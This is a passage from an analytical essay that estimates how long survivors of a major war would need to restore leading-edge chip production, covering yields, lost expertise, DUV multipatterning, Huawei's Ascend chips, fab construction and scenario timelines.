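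A rough calculation helps with the second reply. Suppose a restarted fab's first processors have an average of eight fatal defects each, scattered at random. About one chip in 3,000 would work (e⁻⁸). For half of them to work, engineers would have to cut the average to 0.7. Each wafer would take about three months to process, so they would get about four full rounds of results a year.

| Share of remaining defects removed each round | Rounds needed | Time |
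|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1 year |
| 10% | 24 | 6 years |
| 3% | About 80 | 20 years |

Engineers can test many single steps in days, so 3% a round seems very slow. If Lee's estimate of decades is right, most of that time would probably pass before the first working chip, while untrained people damaged tools they could not replace. An AI might learn more from each round than people would, and might warn workers before they broke something, but it could not get a wafer through the fab much faster.

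An experiment that no one seems to have tried could narrow the disagreement. A crew with no chipmaking experience would get an AI, an idle older production line and its manuals, but no contact with its former staff, and would be timed on how long they took to reach the old yield. A second team would do the same with an AI trained on that line's records. If the first team took months, Cotra's second reply would look strong. If only the second team succeeded, survival would depend on what companies had recorded in time.

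### What to save first, and how quickly it fades

People should be the first priority, especially those who diagnose faults and those who integrate the process steps. Saving two people from every team would be better than saving everyone from a few teams.

Next would come tool settings, process recipes and records of what went wrong, what engineers tried and what fixed it. The records of failures would matter most, because manuals mostly describe machines that work. Paper can be useful decades later. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of notebooks, welding procedures and drawings from Rocky Flats that sit in a vault in Denver.

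Survivors should keep physical samples, such as good wafers, spare mirrors and sealed bottles of each chemical. A chemist can then compare new material with the old sample and look for differences that no record mentions. Video of technicians at work would be cheap to make before a war and might record details nobody would think to write down, such as where they put a capacitor.

The industry would then lose knowledge as people died, fell ill or moved away. Suppose each specialist had a 5% chance of being lost each year. The low estimate for a new EUV scanner in the plant-loss case is 12 years, by which time 54% of specialists would remain. If the industry depended on 1,000 separate skills and only one person had each, about 460 skills would be gone. With three people for each skill, about 97 would be gone, and with five, about 21. After 25 years, even with five people per skill, almost 200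 would be gone unless those people had taught others.

The remaining specialists would also lose skills they stopped using. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues reviewed studies of skill loss and found that people lose mental skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical ones. Diagnosing a fault is mostly a mental skill, so a specialist who had spent ten years farming might still handle a wafer well but be slow to see why it had failed.

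Experts would have to start teaching within the first few years, while they could still do the work themselves. NNSA learned useful things about Fogbank even from a few small machines, and it lost time when it stopped using them. People could learn clean working, fault-finding and process integration at an older fab making simple chips for radios and power stations. The few experts who knew how to align EUV mirrors would need their own apprentices and some real optics for them to practise on, because that skill could not be learned at an older fab.

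## Choosing which generation of chip to make first

An older fab would give apprentices somewhere to practise and would also make chips that people needed. In the plant-loss case, survivors could make only these chips at first. Even if an EUV fab survived, they would have to decide how to divide power, acid and skilled labour between running it and making simpler chips.

### How fine a line light can print

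ASML gives the standard formula for the finest detail that a scanner can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of evenly spaced lines, so it is roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k1 depends on the resist, the mask and the way the light strikes it, and it cannot go below 0.25. With typical values for production:

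- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 40 nm
- EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 = 13 nm

Even at k1 = 0.25, immersion DUV would only reach 36 nm, so survivors could gain little by refining it. Without the water between the lens and the wafer, the numerical aperture falls to about 0.93 and the limit rises to 58 nm.

The finest wires on a 28 nm chip have a half-pitch of about 45 nm, which an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. On a 7 nm chip the half-pitch is about 20 nm, half the scanner's limit for a single exposure.

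### Printing one layer several times

Fabs get past the limit with multipatterning, which builds one layer from several coarser patterns. In the simplest version, the fab prints and etches every second line, then prints and etches the lines in between. In another version, which needs only one exposure, the fab prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Each line leaves two thin walls of film, which become the new lines, so the half-pitch drops from 40 nm to 20 nm, or to 10 nm if the fab repeats the process.

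These halving methods produce only long parallel lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*, written before 7 nm production began, cites ASML's count of 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip with DUV alone and 9 with EUV alone. The count is probably fair even though ASML had EUV machines to sell, because it sold the DUV machines too. For 5 nm wiring, imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* describes a DUV route that halves the line spacing twice and then needs three more masks to cut the lines.

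Every lithography step also requires etching, cleaning and measuring. If each step and the work around it ruined 1% of chips, 71% would survive 34 steps and 91% would survive nine. If each ruined 3%, only about a third would survive 34 steps, compared with three-quarters for nine. Beginners would therefore lose many more chips to multipatterning than TSMC did. Multipatterning also requires the patterns to line up. ASML's best immersion scanners place one layer over another to within 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE recently won a contract for a simpler DUV scanner with a tolerance of 15 nm. An error that large would put many 20 nm lines almost on top of their neighbours.

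Machine time matters less for a small fab. A line that started 5,000 wafers a month would need about 2 million exposures a year for the 34 steps. One of ASML's fastest immersion scanners, running 6,000 hours a year at 330 wafers an hour, could do nearly all of them. With homemade scanners that printed 20 wafers an hour, the fab would need 17.

Time in the fab is a bigger drawback. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, JP Morgan estimates that China's SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged AI processor, while TSMC takes about three months at similar nodes. The difference would slow learning as well as output. The team in the earlier example, which needed 24 rounds to reach a good yield, would take 16 years at SMIC's pace instead of six at TSMC's.

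### Five generations compared

Fewer companies have made the most advanced chips with each generation. In 2001, 18 chipmakers could make 130 nm chips, then the most advanced, according to SVMI's *Foundry Wars Begin*. When GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm in 2018, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still pursuing the most advanced chips, Communications of the ACM reported, though SMIC later reached 7 nm too. The table's counts for the three oldest generations are rough estimates for today.

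| Generation | Lithography | Makers | Where the fabs are | What the chips can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 micrometres | Ultraviolet lamps | Dozens, plus universities | Most industrial countries | Pump and motor controls, 1980s home computers |
| 90 nm | Dry DUV | About 20 | East Asia, US, Europe, Israel, Russia | Engine and grid controllers, PCs of the mid-2000s |
| 28 nm | Immersion DUV, one exposure for most layers | About 10 | East Asia, Singapore, US, Germany, France | Phones and servers of the early 2010s; AI models spread over many chips |
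| 7 nm without EUV | Immersion DUV with multipatterning | 3 (TSMC, Intel, SMIC) | Taiwan, US, Israel, China | Large AI models, with more chips and power |
| 5 nm and below | EUV for the finest layers, DUV for the rest | 3 (TSMC, Samsung, Intel) | Taiwan, South Korea, US, Ireland | The largest AI models |

Older fabs are more numerous but unevenly spread. The OECD finds that China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States hold nearly 90% of the world's wafer capacity across all types of chip. By its figures, China alone can process 4.23 million wafers a month of logic at older nodes, and it also leads in power and analog chips. A war that spared Europe but destroyed East Asia would therefore eliminate a large share of the world's older fabs.

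One person can make a chip of the coarsest generation. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, used second-hand equipment in his parents' garage to make a chip with about 1,200 transistors, roughly a third as many as the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple II home computer of 1977. His chip was a simple test array, not a processor, and he could order wafers and chemicals by post. Still, a university laboratory with a few experienced people could probably make a useful controller of this generation within a year or two.

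### AI without EUV in China

China has never had an EUV machine in production, so its AI chips are the best evidence of what a DUV fab could do for an AI. The leading ones are Huawei's Ascend chips, and SMIC makes the newest of them on its 7 nm-class N+3 process. According to the research group Epoch AI, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for NVIDIA's latest accelerators. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that engineers who took apart a phone chip made on N+3 also found a significant gap in energy efficiency.

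Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as NVIDIA's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of NVIDIA's output for the year, but it would be a very large supply for a postwar world.

Huawei built the 950 from two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the previous model, probably to improve yield. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of small phone chips (137 square millimetres) work, the same density of defects leaves only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. At that density, 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work. Survivors with a poor manufacturing process could also join several small dies in one package, but they would need a good packaging line.

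Sources disagree about what limits Huawei's chip production. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) points to SMIC's factories. Epoch AI blames high-bandwidth memory, because Chinese-made stacks would be enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. A rough calculation favours Epoch AI. At a 35% yield, a wafer would give about 25 Ascend 950s, so 1.5 million would take 60,000 wafers. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC's capacity at 22 nm and below could reach 50,000 to 60,000 wafers or more a month in 2026. Only part of that is 7 nm, phone chips and other companies' chips use some of it, and the true yield may be lower, but memory still looks scarcer. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips will use slower memory, similar to that in phones. Survivors who restarted a 7 nm logic fab without a memory fab would probably have to use it too.

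Some of these chips used parts from outside mainland China. The 2025 model, the Ascend 910C, contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. It is still fair evidence that AI does not need EUV, because TSMC had begun making 7 nm chips using only DUV in 2018, but it is weak evidence that SMIC could have made the chip on its own.

The chips can run large models. The Chinese company DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend, and Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* cites a Reuters report that Ascend chips were also used for part of the training, though Huawei did not specify which part. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had earlier sent its own engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA. Immature software seems to have been at least partly to blame, and survivors with a new chip design would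 face the same problem.

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips and uses nearly four times as much power as NVIDIA's comparable 72-chip rack, Tom's Hardware reports. It also does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic, so it needs about 2.4 times as much power for the same work. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* argues that this is a sensible tradeoff in China, where electricity is plentiful, but electricity might not be plentiful after a war.

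### Could survivors build new DUV machines?

A 7 nm fab without EUV still depends on ASML, which has 98.7% of the market for immersion scanners. Nikon has the rest. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, July 2026) names Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, as the maker of China's own version. The company reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

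The machines' design resembles a scanner ASML introduced in 2008. They reportedly print 28 nm chips in single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning, but nobody has published their speed or accuracy, and they need more testing. Analysts at JP Morgan noted that making a handful of machines is different from making ones that run reliably for thousands of wafers. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts still come from Japan, and that late deliveries held the 2026 total to about five machines.

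The AI Futures Project expects Chinese immersion machines to reach large-scale 7 nm production between 2032 and 2038. ASML took 8 to 11 years to get from a machine like China's 2025 prototype to large-scale 7 nm production. China has also struggled with older scanners. SMEE has worked on lithography since 2002, but its 90 nm machine has had negligible sales, according to the AI Futures Project.

Survivors would do better to choose a generation of chip that they could make with the scanners they still had than one that required building new scanners. They would have many more deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners to search for than extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) ones. ASML delivers about 130 immersion scanners, the most advanced type of DUV scanner, in a typical year. Ten years of deliveries would come to about 1,300, several times the number of EUV scanners in use. DUV scanners also don't use the tin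 plasma that wears out EUV scanners.

### How many old chips match one new one?

NVIDIA's B300 is one of the main accelerators of 2026. It does roughly 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, reads its memory at 8 terabytes a second, and draws about 1.1 kilowatts.

The best real example at 28 nm is Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which the company began using in 2015. It did up to 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second on at most 75 watts, but it read its memory at only 34 gigabytes a second. Memory speed often limits language models more than calculation speed does, so the table shows both. The power figure for the Ascend 950DT, the version with fast memory, assumes that it is about as efficient as the chips in CloudMatrix.

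| Chip | Chips to match a B300's arithmetic | Chips to match its memory speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300 (EUV) | 1 | 1 | 1.1 kW |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (7 nm) | 4 or 5 | 2 | 2–3 kW |
| Google's first TPU (28 nm) | 49 | 235 | 4 kW for arithmetic, 18 kW for memory speed |

According to Epoch AI's figures, the B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend at arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, which both newer chips support. At 90 nm, a chip of the same size would hold about a tenth as many transistors as at 28 nm, so matching the B300's arithmetic would take around 500 chips even if they ran as fast.

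At 28 nm, powering and connecting enough chips would be a bigger obstacle than making them. A wafer holds about 175 dies the size of the TPU. If 70% worked, a fab starting 5,000 wafers a month could make enough chips each month to match about 12,000 B300s in arithmetic speed, or 2,600 in memory speed. But matching 10,000 B300s would take half a million to over 2 million chips, mounted on circuit boards and wired together. They would draw 37 to 176 megawatts, compared with 11 for the B300s. Synchronizing that many chips would also take up some of their computing time.

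The first TPU also could only run models that had been trained on other machines. A 28 nm chip designed for training would need more complex arithmetic and probably more power. But engineers have learned a great deal about AI chips since 2015, and a new 28 nm design with faster memory could come much closer to the lower power figure.

### Controllers or accelerators first?

Power stations, water pumps, locomotives and factory machines contain small chips that take measurements and switch equipment on or off. Most of these chips are made with old processes. Random Narratives' *The Global Semiconductor Ecosystem*, an anonymous guide, lists 90 to 40 nm for the chips that control car engines. In 2021 a shortage of such parts, many costing a few dollars, kept carmakers from building millions of vehicles.

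AI data centres need older chips as well. SMIC's record sales in the third quarter of 2026 came partly from unexpectedly strong demand for controllers and power-management chips, which the company counted as AI-related (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Survivors who made only accelerators would soon lack the supporting chips needed to run them.

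Controllers would take up little factory space. A 200 mm wafer holds over 1,000 dies of 25 square millimetres, so 1,000 wafers a month would give about 12 million working controllers a year. The two kinds of chip would compete more for engineers, chemicals and electricity than for factory space.

The argument for making AI chips first is that a capable AI might speed up everything else, including the design of controllers, and that survivors could salvage controllers from cars and washing machines for years. But they could also salvage accelerators from data centres, for as long as the accelerators lasted. NVIDIA will sell an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026 alone. If 1% of them survived a war and each drew a kilowatt, they would need about 59 megawatts before cooling, which a damaged grid might not be able to spare. As long as working accelerators sat idle for lack of power, a controller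 that kept a generator running would do more to help run AI than a new accelerator would.

The balance would shift once old accelerators began to run out, and survivors would need to start preparing years before that. The AI Futures Project reports that Chinese industry leaders have proposed first securing a complete 28 nm supply chain, then making 14 nm production stable, and finally running a trial line at 7 nm. This sequence would also suit the plant-loss case. Survivors could make controllers and simple AI chips at 28 nm while the same staff learned multipatterning for the 7 nm line.

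A surviving EUV fab should keep running, even if only at a few wafers a week, so that its engineers keep their skills while older fabs make the controllers. In the specialist-loss case, survivors would probably have to start at 90 nm or coarser, even if a more advanced fab stood nearby, because beginners working at 90 nm or coarser would mostly ruin wafers and cheap tools rather than irreplaceable scanners.

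## Estimating the time to renewed leading-edge production

A surviving older fab could be making controllers again within months. The date of the next leading-edge chip is harder to estimate, because it depends on several long projects and on which of them have to wait for the others. Nobody can print wafers without a scanner, or raise the yield without wafers to test. But one team can put up the fab while a second builds the scanner and a third works on photoresist. The sums are therefore:

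- Time to the first working chip = the wait before work starts + the longest of the parallel projects + the time to process the first wafers
- Time to volume output = the time to the first working chip + the time to raise the yield

When projects run in parallel, the longest one determines the time to renewed production. In the plant-loss case, where leading-edge fabs and EUV toolmaking are both gone, the low estimate for a new EUV scanner is 12 years. If a fab takes three years to build, building it in two would not shorten the total. But the fab would have to be ready by the end of year nine, because engineers would spend the last three years testing the scanner on wafers there.

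A group of parallel projects also tends to take longer than the estimate for any one project. If five projects each have an independent 80% chance of finishing within ten years, the chance that all five do is only 33%.

### Building and filling a fab

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) analysed about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. On average, production began 682 days after construction started. The average was 584 days in Japan and 781 in Southeast Asia. These figures exclude the time spent getting permits beforehand, which survivors could probably skip.

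People rebuilding the industry could not avoid the labour of constructing a fab. According to figures in Semiconductor Digest from Exyte, a company that has worked on nearly 300 fabs, a large modern fab has about 2,000 tools, costs more than $20 billion and takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work. If each builder worked 2,000 hours a year, 5,000 builders would need three to four years, and 1,000 would need 15 to 20.

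Exyte built one very large fab in Taiwan in about 20 months, while American fabs take 38 months from permits and design to the first wafers. Herbert Blaschitz, an Exyte executive, attributes much of the gap to experience. Construction drawings in Taiwan leave out about half of the detail in Western drawings, because the crews do the work every day and don't need it. Survivors who found Taiwanese drawings would lack that detail.

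A small fab would need far fewer tools and builders, and survivors might be able to convert an older fab. TSMC plans to close two old fabs and use the space to support leading-edge work. An old building would save the most time if its floors were strong enough and its ceilings high enough for an EUV scanner, which is much bigger than most tools.

TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. TSMC's second Arizona fab fits this timeline. The building was complete by April 2026, but volume production will not begin until the second half of 2027, at least 14 months later.

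Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* states that TSMC's first Arizona fab took nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, but construction began in 2021 and volume production in late 2024, less than four years later. The five-year figure fits only if counted from TSMC's announcement of the project in 2020. The same article reports that TSMC now expects to build in Arizona at close to its Taiwanese pace of about two years per fab, so survivors would probably also build their second fab faster than their first.

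### From one working chip to thousands

Survivors could make a single working chip long before they could make enough to be useful. In the earlier example of a newly restarted fab, about one processor in 3,000 worked. With 60 large dies on a wafer, the fab would need around 50 wafers to make one working processor. Making 10,000 would take 500,000 wafers, or more than eight years of output from a fab that starts 5,000 wafers a month. Once half the dies worked, making 10,000 would take about 330 wafers.

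Wei's estimate of one to two years for the ramp assumes access to TSMC's engineers and suppliers. It roughly matches the time taken by the fastest team in the earlier example, which reached a 50% yield in a year. A slower team needed 24 rounds of wafers, or six years.

Shorter rounds would save a lot of time. Bits&Chips' *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* reports that Rapidus, the new Japanese chipmaker, promises to finish urgent wafers in 15 days. At that speed, 24 rounds would take about a year. Rapidus has not yet shown this in mass production, but the approach suits a small, nearly empty fab because wafers would not have to queue for tools, which takes up much of their time in a busy fab.

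In January 2026 Wei said that customers need two to three years to learn to design a complex chip for a new process, then one or two more to qualify it and raise output, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter*. A fab that restarts its old process can reuse its old designs and masks. If survivors have to develop a new process, designers could do most of their work while others build the scanner, so design would rarely be the longest project.

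### How long before anyone could start?

In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, examined a large Soviet attack on American military and economic targets. It described the aftermath as a race to restore production before survivors used up their stocks of food, fuel and tools. If they were too slow, they would have to consume less, which would probably reduce production further. OTA thought this spiral could end in something like a medieval economy. For example, if 10% of a country's machines wore out each year and survivors could replace only 6%, the number of machines would fall by 4% a year. After 15 years, 54% would be left, and survivors would have no reason to assign engineers to advanced chips.

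The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought enough equipment would probably survive. It worried more about organisational problems, such as how to pay workers, keep roads safe and settle who owned a half-ruined factory. Chipmaking would be very vulnerable to these problems because it depends on so many companies trusting one another to deliver.

In a separate case, OTA considered a smaller attack on oil refineries alone. It still expected restoring an adequate fuel supply to take years, partly because the attack would kill many of the people who knew how to build and run refineries. Similar losses could delay chipmaking even longer, because far fewer people can build an EUV scanner than a refinery.

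Greene, Stokley and Christian (1979), in *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, reviewed the American research for the Federal Emergency Management Agency and interviewed more than 40 scientists and officials. The kind of attack they considered would destroy about half of US manufacturing capacity and damage another fifth. They found no single factor that would rule out recovery, but no way to prove that the country would recover. Returning to the prewar population and economy would take several decades without mass immigration.

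Economists also tried to model the problem. Winter's *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (1963) worked out limits on what the surviving resources could produce, but did not predict what people would do with them. A 1979 FEMA model, which appears in The Black Vault's *Three Volume 1979 FEMA Study Economic Recovery Following Nuclear Attack*, addressed that behavior by exploring whether an economy would recover or collapse on its own and whether better management could change the outcome.

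These studies are probably too optimistic for a global war. They mostly considered one country, and they predate the 1980s research on soot and climate. Greene and his colleagues expected any change in climate to be brief. In 2024, Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated that a worldwide loss of electricity and industry would cut staple crop yields by roughly a third to a half once farmers had used up their fertiliser, pesticide and fuel. More people would then have to farm, leaving fewer for other work.

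Hirshleifer (1965) argued in *Economic Recovery* that the historical record does not justify pessimism about eventual recovery from a nuclear war. Germany and Japan were considerable economic powers again within ten years of their defeat in 1945 (Econlib). But both had help from the United States, whose industry was intact, whereas after a global nuclear war there might be no undamaged country to help. Both could also import what they lacked, most of their engineers were alive, and bombing had destroyed only a small share of Germany's machine tools.

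Chip engineers could start before a full recovery, once they had food, security, some electricity and a government or company willing to support them. Reaching that point might take one to five years where the fabs had survived, and two to ten after heavier damage.

### How many people would it take, and who would pay?

OTA thought that a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favourable circumstances, but a leading-edge chip industry would need a larger population. TSMC has over 83,000 employees, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, and ASML has more than 44,000. Other companies, with their own workforces, make the silicon wafers, resist, mirrors and memory.

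Survivors would want much less output, but a fab needs many specialists however few wafers it makes. Suppose a small industry that covered every stage needed 50,000 people. If half the survivors worked, and one worker in 200 could be spared for chips, supporting the industry would take a population of 20 million. The 50,000 is a guess, and doubling it would double the population required. That population would also have to include the right specialists, so several regions would probably have to trade.

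A small region would also struggle to power a fab. Rich countries use an average of about 1 kilowatt of electricity per person. If a region of 20 million people could still generate a tenth of that per person, it would have 2,000 megawatts, and a 100-megawatt fab would use 5% of it. In a region of 2 million, the same fab would use half, which few governments could justify while hospitals and water pumps were short of power.

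Ordinary customers would not pay for the industry either. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, which it could afford because its revenue was $35.9 billion in the first quarter alone. High-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 61% of that revenue and smartphones 26%. Both markets would shrink enormously after a war. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade group, warns that political tensions alone could deprive the industry of the global scale it needs to pay for innovation. Survivors could avoid some of the cost of innovation by copying a known process instead of developing the next one.

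Governments are the remaining possible source of funding. The Soviet Union kept funding its atomic bomb project during the famine of 1946–47, so a government can fund advanced technology while its people are hungry if it thinks its survival is at stake. It might think its survival depends on leading-edge chips for weapons, codebreaking or AI, but it would first have to believe that older chips were not good enough.

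### Adding up the four cases

The table below gives our own rough estimates, in years. The projects in the three middle rows run in parallel, so the total includes only the longest. We count only production that survivors could sustain, not a last batch made from old stocks.

| Stage | Supply-cut | Toolmaker-loss | Plant-loss | Specialist-loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before work starts | 1–5 | 1–5 | 2–10 | 2–10 | Cold War studies; Germany and Japan after 1945 |
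| Restart or build a fab | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 | 3–10 | 5–15 | Factory accidents; VerWey; TSMC |
| Replace missing materials | 1.5–7.5 | 1.5–7.5 | 1.5–7.5 | 3–15 | Past shortages; the earlier example of 20 missing inputs |
| Restore the supply of EUV machines | 0 | 3–12 | 12–25 | 22–44 | ASML's history; China's project |
| Process the first wafers | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | Two to four passes of three months |
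| Raise the yield | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–6 | 2–6 | TSMC; the earlier example of 24 rounds |

| Case | First working chip | Volume output | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-cut, low | 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Materials |
| Supply-cut, high | 5 + 7.5 + 1 = 13.5 | 13.5 + 2 = 15.5 | Materials |
| Toolmaker-loss, low | 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 | The missing toolmaker |
| Toolmaker-loss, high | 5 + 12 + 1 = 18 | 18 + 2 = 20 | The missing toolmaker |
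| Plant-loss, low | 2 + 12 + 0.5 = 14.5 | 14.5 + 1 = 15.5 | EUV scanner |
| Plant-loss, high | 10 + 25 + 1 = 36 | 36 + 6 = 42 | EUV scanner |
| Specialist-loss, low | 2 + 22 + 0.5 = 24.5 | 24.5 + 2 = 26.5 | EUV scanner and training |
| Specialist-loss, high | 10 + 44 + 1 = 55 | 55 + 6 = 61 | EUV scanner and training |

The estimates for the specialist-loss case are the weakest. Commercial development of EUV took 22 years. The low figure applies if survivors save about as much time by having the designs as they lose by training new people, and the high figure applies if they work at half the original speed. No one has rebuilt an industry this complex after losing most of its experts, so even the high figure could be too low.

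In the plant-loss case, the first working chip could come up to three years earlier than the table shows, because it might be made during the scanner's trials. But the fab would also need hundreds of etching, deposition and measuring tools. The table allows up to ten years to build and equip the fab, and this could become the longest project if the makers of those tools were gone too.

The zero for EUV machines in the supply-cut case assumes that ASML's spare parts could reach the fab again by the time the missing materials did. If the parts couldn't, the fab would be in much the same position as in the toolmaker-loss case.

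Production there could resume on the old scanners, stop, and then resume again years later. Suppose work starts after one year and obtaining the missing materials takes another year and a half. The fab in the earlier example had enough droplet generators, which supply molten tin for the EUV light, to run two scanners for two and a half years, so the scanners would stop in year five. If replacing the lost toolmaker took 12 years, new parts would not arrive until year 13, after an eight-year gap. If engineers could rebuild each of the fab's 40 droplet generators three times, at 1,000 hours per rebuild, the two scanners could run for another ten years, until year 15, and there might be no gap. Learning to repair this part could therefore shorten the gap as much as several years of progress on new machines.

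The high totals assume that every stage is slow. That would be very unlikely if the stages were independent, but a shortage of food, power or skilled people would slow all of them together, which makes the high totals more plausible.

### What others estimated for smaller disasters

BCG and SIA estimated that if the world permanently lost Taiwan's contract chipmakers, other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to build enough capacity to replace them. The estimate assumes that the rest of the world is intact and can order everything it needs. Three years seems about right as a minimum. If half of the roughly 300 EUV machines in use are in Taiwan, ASML would need more than two years to replace them at its planned 2026 rate, even if it sold to nobody else.

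BCG and SIA also looked at C4F6, a gas that fabs use to etch flash memory. Three suppliers, in Japan, Russia and South Korea, made most of it. If one of them shut permanently, flash production could be restricted for two to three years until others added capacity. That supports the low end of the estimates for materials, since survivors would probably have to replace more than one gas.

Making each region of the world self-sufficient in semiconductors would cost at least $1 trillion upfront and raise chip prices by 35–65%, according to SIA's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*. These figures are for peacetime, with every supplier available. A war that ended trade would push survivors towards similar self-sufficiency without that money or those suppliers.

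Estimates of the damage from a war over Taiwan mostly concern the wider economy. Insurance Journal (2026) gives first-year losses of 11% of GDP for China, 6.6% for the United States and 23% for South Korea. In Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection*, the Taiwanese researcher Scott Huang says one missile on a key site in Hsinchu would probably mean no new iPhones for three years. His figure is a remark rather than a modelled estimate, but it is close to BCG and SIA's minimum.

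Some people in the American chip industry are more pessimistic and think losing Taiwan would set the rest of the world back by a decade or more. They assume that Taiwan's engineers would be lost along with its fabs, leaving companies elsewhere with new buildings but poor yields. Taiwan has more than 90% of TSMC's capacity and 87% of its staff, according to SemiAnalysis, so this assumption matters a great deal. If many of the engineers escaped, they could teach others within a few years, judging by the Arizona fab. If they did not, a decade seems plausible even with ASML and every materials supplier still in business.

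In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) treated war as one of ten obstacles to AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, assuming that the world was otherwise on course for such AI, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay the AI past 2042. Together, these give a 30% chance of a delay from war, mostly from a possible conflict over Taiwan. They estimated a 10% chance of nuclear war between great powers, and a 70% chance that such a war would be severe enough to cause the delay.

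These percentages are a poor guide to how long recovery would take. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if such AI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years before then, so a delay of only a few years could push it past that date. If it came much sooner, a later war could not prevent its arrival but would still cut off its supply of new chips.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, described what would happen if the company's fabs were cut off from their suppliers. He said that an invasion would make them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis.

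### Reasons for a faster recovery, or none

A war might spare whole regions. A fab in an intact Japan, for example, would lack few materials. Survivors would also know which designs worked, so they would not have to repeat ASML's experiments with xenon.

Governments can also move quickly when they are frightened. After Japan captured most of the world's natural rubber supply in 1942, the United States raised its production of synthetic rubber from a few thousand tonnes in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. But the United States had an undamaged economy and a fairly well-understood chemical process, so the task was closer to replacing hydrofluoric acid than to replacing Zeiss. Urgency would help most if governments focused on the longest project. In the plant-loss case, halving the time needed for a new scanner would save at least six years, while doubling the number of builders at the fab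 might save none. AI could also shorten many of the projects.

Survivors might never make leading-edge chips again. OTA's spiral could cause this, but so could weak demand, even without a collapse. Engineers know how to build a supersonic airliner, but no airline has flown one since Concorde retired in 2003, because too few people would pay for it. Survivors with plenty of 28 nm chips might likewise decide that EUV isn't worth the money. Each year they waited, more of the people who could teach the next generation would retire or die.

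A longer project is also more likely to be abandoned. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that a new war, a change of government or a famine permanently ends the work. An industry that needed four years to reach volume output would have an 89% chance of doing so. One that needed 15.5 years, the low estimate for the plant-loss case, would have a 62% chance, and one that needed 42 years would have a 28% chance.

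## Running and improving an AI on the chips that already exist

If the estimates for the four cases are right, leading-edge chips would not be available in volume until between 4 and 61 years after a war. Until then, an AI would have to run on accelerators made before the war. How long those last depends on how fast they fail, how well technicians can repair them, and how much electricity is available. Whether the AI could improve in the meantime depends on how far better software can make up for lost hardware.

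### How the hardware fails

An accelerator can fail in several places. Current slowly pushes metal atoms along the thinnest wires until one breaks, and transistors switch more slowly as they age. Solder joints crack as the chip heats and cools, because silicon and circuit boards expand by different amounts. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also at risk because it sits right next to a hot processor. Technicians cannot detach it, so one bad stack can make the whole accelerator unusable.

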